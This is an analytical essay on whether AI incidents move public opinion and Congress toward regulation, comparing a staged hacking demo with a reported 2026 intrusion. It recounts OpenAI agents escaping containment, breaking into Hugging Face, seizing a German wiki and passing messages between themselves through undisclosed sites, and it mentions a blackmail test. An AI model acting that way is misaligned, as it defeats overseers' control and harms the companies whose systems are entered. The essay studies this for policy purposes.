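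A fair test of Sutskever's claim would show some people a recording of Mythos breaking into a simulated bank, give others a written account of the same attack, and give a third group neither. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, an experiment registered for June 2026, comes closer to this format by randomly assigning people to one of three video conditions and then measuring their support for regulating AI. But most of its other questions are about jobs, income and inequality, so it was not designed around dangerous abilities.

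Surveys are harder to interpret than experiments. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that people who scored higher on a test of their knowledge of AI capabilities were more likely to support strong regulation. Learning about AI may make people favour regulation, or people who already worry about AI may read more about it. In the same survey, frequent users, people in the technology industry and self-described experts had views closer to those of the low scorers. Still, this difference between knowing about AI and using it matches the experiments.

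### From the public to officials

Almost everyone in these experiments was a member of the public who answered questions within minutes or days of seeing the message. Officials have staff who can check a claim, party leaders who can punish a vote, and companies that lobby them. They may also be harder to surprise. A shift of a quarter of a point on a scale shows that a message had an effect, but not that a senator would take time from another bill to act on it.

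There is very little direct research on officials. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) found only one earlier study of American policymakers' opinions on AI, a survey of 690 local officials that asked about technologies such as self-driving vehicles and autonomous surgery. Local officials don't decide whether OpenAI may release a model, and members of Congress are hard to study because they are few, busy and unlikely to let a researcher randomly choose who gets a briefing.

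Public opinion can influence governments through elections. A poll that asked the same question before and after the Mythos preview on 7 April 2026 could show whether voters became more worried during the spring, but not whether Mythos was the reason. Voters were also hearing about jobs and data centres, and most would have seen only headlines about the preview. The evidence would be more persuasive if worry rose more among people who had heard of Mythos than among similar people who had not.

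Political consultants have started to test how voters react to accounts of such events. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the firm Engagious, describes how groups of conservative and liberal men and women reacted to messages about AI in July and August. One story in favour of safety rules worked with all the groups. It began with familiar problems such as jobs, privacy and harm to children, moved on to OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, and ended with future catastrophes.

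The order is sensible because it starts with what people already believe. But focus groups are small, and the participants heard about the break-in as part of a longer argument, so Engagious's results don't show how much the break-in added or whether a staged demonstration at the same point would have worked as well.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In 2026, OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke out of the company's systems and got into those of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. Thousands of agents were involved, according to WPLG's *Lawmakers pay growing attention to AI risks* (2026).

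Other disclosures followed. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) reports that the agents had coordinated their escape and taken over a German wiki for two months. In the second week of September, six research groups said that the agents had passed messages to each other through at least ten more websites that nobody had disclosed.

The incident fits the definition of a warning shot much better than Mythos Preview does, because it happened to a real company that had not agreed to take part. Nobody staged it, so it also avoids the objection that most often weakens staged tests, which is that the testers wrote the scenario to get the result they wanted. A sceptic could say this about Anthropic's blackmail test.

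A knowledgeable optimist could still explain the agents' behaviour after the event, because developers train agents to finish tasks despite obstacles, and an agent may treat a security barrier as one more obstacle. But that explanation doesn't support the belief that a careful company would never let it happen. OpenAI presumably meant to contain its agents and failed to do so. Byrnes thought only a disaster could change the mind of someone who trusted institutions that much, but a smaller failure like this one can also count as evidence.

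Something similar happened after Microsoft's chatbot Sydney threatened users in 2023. *AI scares and changing public beliefs* describes how Gary Marcus became more concerned about AI while still doubting that language models were really intelligent. It attributes the change largely to how fast OpenAI and Microsoft had released their products and how this pushed Google to hurry too. Marcus had learned how the companies behaved, which he could not have learned from any preview of an ability. Three years later he dismissed much of the alarm about Mythos.

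Accidents have disadvantages as evidence too. Nobody chooses what they show, and the company responsible has reasons to say little. Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher, had to work out afterwards what happened at Hugging Face. The victims of an accident also get no warning, whereas a developer planning a demonstration can invite independent testers beforehand and give defenders time to prepare.

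### Congress in September

By 10 September, senators from both parties were questioning OpenAI about the break-in. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont invited senators to a private briefing on 16 September with three speakers: Cotra, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. Stan noted that none of the speakers were from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta.

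That choice avoided a problem with the House committee's session in May, where Anthropic's staff demonstrated their own product. But it introduced another bias, since Hinton and Tegmark were already well known for their warnings. Cotra's part was the most useful for a doubtful senator, because Cotra could describe a particular event and answer questions about the evidence.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, pressed Senate leaders for a vote on their bill to create a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems. In a letter quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), they wrote that recent incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about AI agents' ability to damage computer infrastructure, and that industry-led evaluations were not enough.

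The letter is better evidence of influence than the order of events alone, because Hawley and Blumenthal gave the incidents as their reason. But it doesn't show that the incidents changed their minds. They had introduced the bill in 2025, so they wanted federal testing long before the agents escaped. They may have mentioned the incidents to persuade colleagues.

Other lawmakers revived their own proposals. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who once said he could not legislate on fear alone, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, were promoting a bill that would require a human-operated "kill switch". Lieu also suggested creating a bipartisan committee on AI if Democrats won the House. Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, were campaigning for their broader Frontier Act.

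The people who controlled the timetable were less impressed. On 13 September House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress should "not smother American innovation" with burdensome rules, and he signalled that the House would not act before its six-week break, which ran until after the November elections. The next day President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. His tone later softened, and in November Reuters reported that he didn't mind "guardrails" as long as they did not leave the country far behind China.

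By early December there were three major proposals for regulating frontier AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), and none was law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ in how much they demand of developers:

- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
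- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm others through unintended actions.

The last of these addresses the Hugging Face incident most directly. A rule about releasing models might not have stopped agents that escaped from inside the company, but on-site evaluators might have noticed weak containment. Liability would also give a company a financial reason to prevent another escape.

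### Did real harm move lawmakers further?

The break-in seems to have changed the discussion in Congress more than the spring preview did. After Anthropic's demonstration in May, members of the House committee talked mostly about getting the model to defenders and keeping ahead of China. In September, lawmakers from both parties were asking for ways to monitor AI systems and switch them off. Lawmakers would be more likely to ask for those measures after an AI escapes than after learning of a flaw in a web browser.

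Formal results, however, favor the preview, which helped produce an executive order in eight weeks, while the autumn's bills were still pending in December. But a president can sign an order alone, while a controversial bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, so the difference may be due more to the branch of government involved than to the events themselves.

| | Mythos Preview | Hugging Face intrusion |
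|---|---|---|
| What it showed | AI could find and exploit software flaws | A company had failed to contain its agents |
| Who had presented it to Congress | The developer | An outside investigator, among others |
| What members mainly wanted | Access for defenders and a lead over China | Monitoring, testing and a way to stop AI |
| New federal law by early December | None | None |

Warnings from AI companies' own staff in September also confound the comparison. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Several other current and former employees gave public warnings at about the same time.

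Solender credits those warnings with reviving existing bills, and says several new efforts began the week after them. The break-in at Hugging Face was first reported in July. If it alone had been enough, more of this activity might have come sooner, although Congress is usually away for much of August. The warnings may have worked because the break-in made them believable. Coxon himself used the agents' present behaviour to argue about what more capable ones might do.

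The spring preview appears to have achieved little in Congress, but it may have made the later accident more persuasive. By September, some lawmakers had watched Mythos attack a simulated bank, and many more had read about it. They already accepted that AI could hack, so the news from Hugging Face only had to convince them that it might do so without permission. The preview's effect can't be confirmed, because the events happened in only one order.

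The approaching elections could have encouraged action or delayed it. Candidates who thought voters were frightened had a reason to be seen acting, while leaders had a reason to postpone a vote that might divide their party. By November, the Government Accountability Office's tests of public chatbots had given legislators another reason to worry, so later promises can't be credited to the break-in alone.

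Even a serious accident may not produce a law quickly if the proposal isn't ready. Officials had one ready when the fake Biden call came in 2024. In September 2026 Congress had several proposals but had not agreed on any. Solender points out that Congress last passed a series of large bipartisan laws after the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol, which were far larger shocks than a break-in at a software company.
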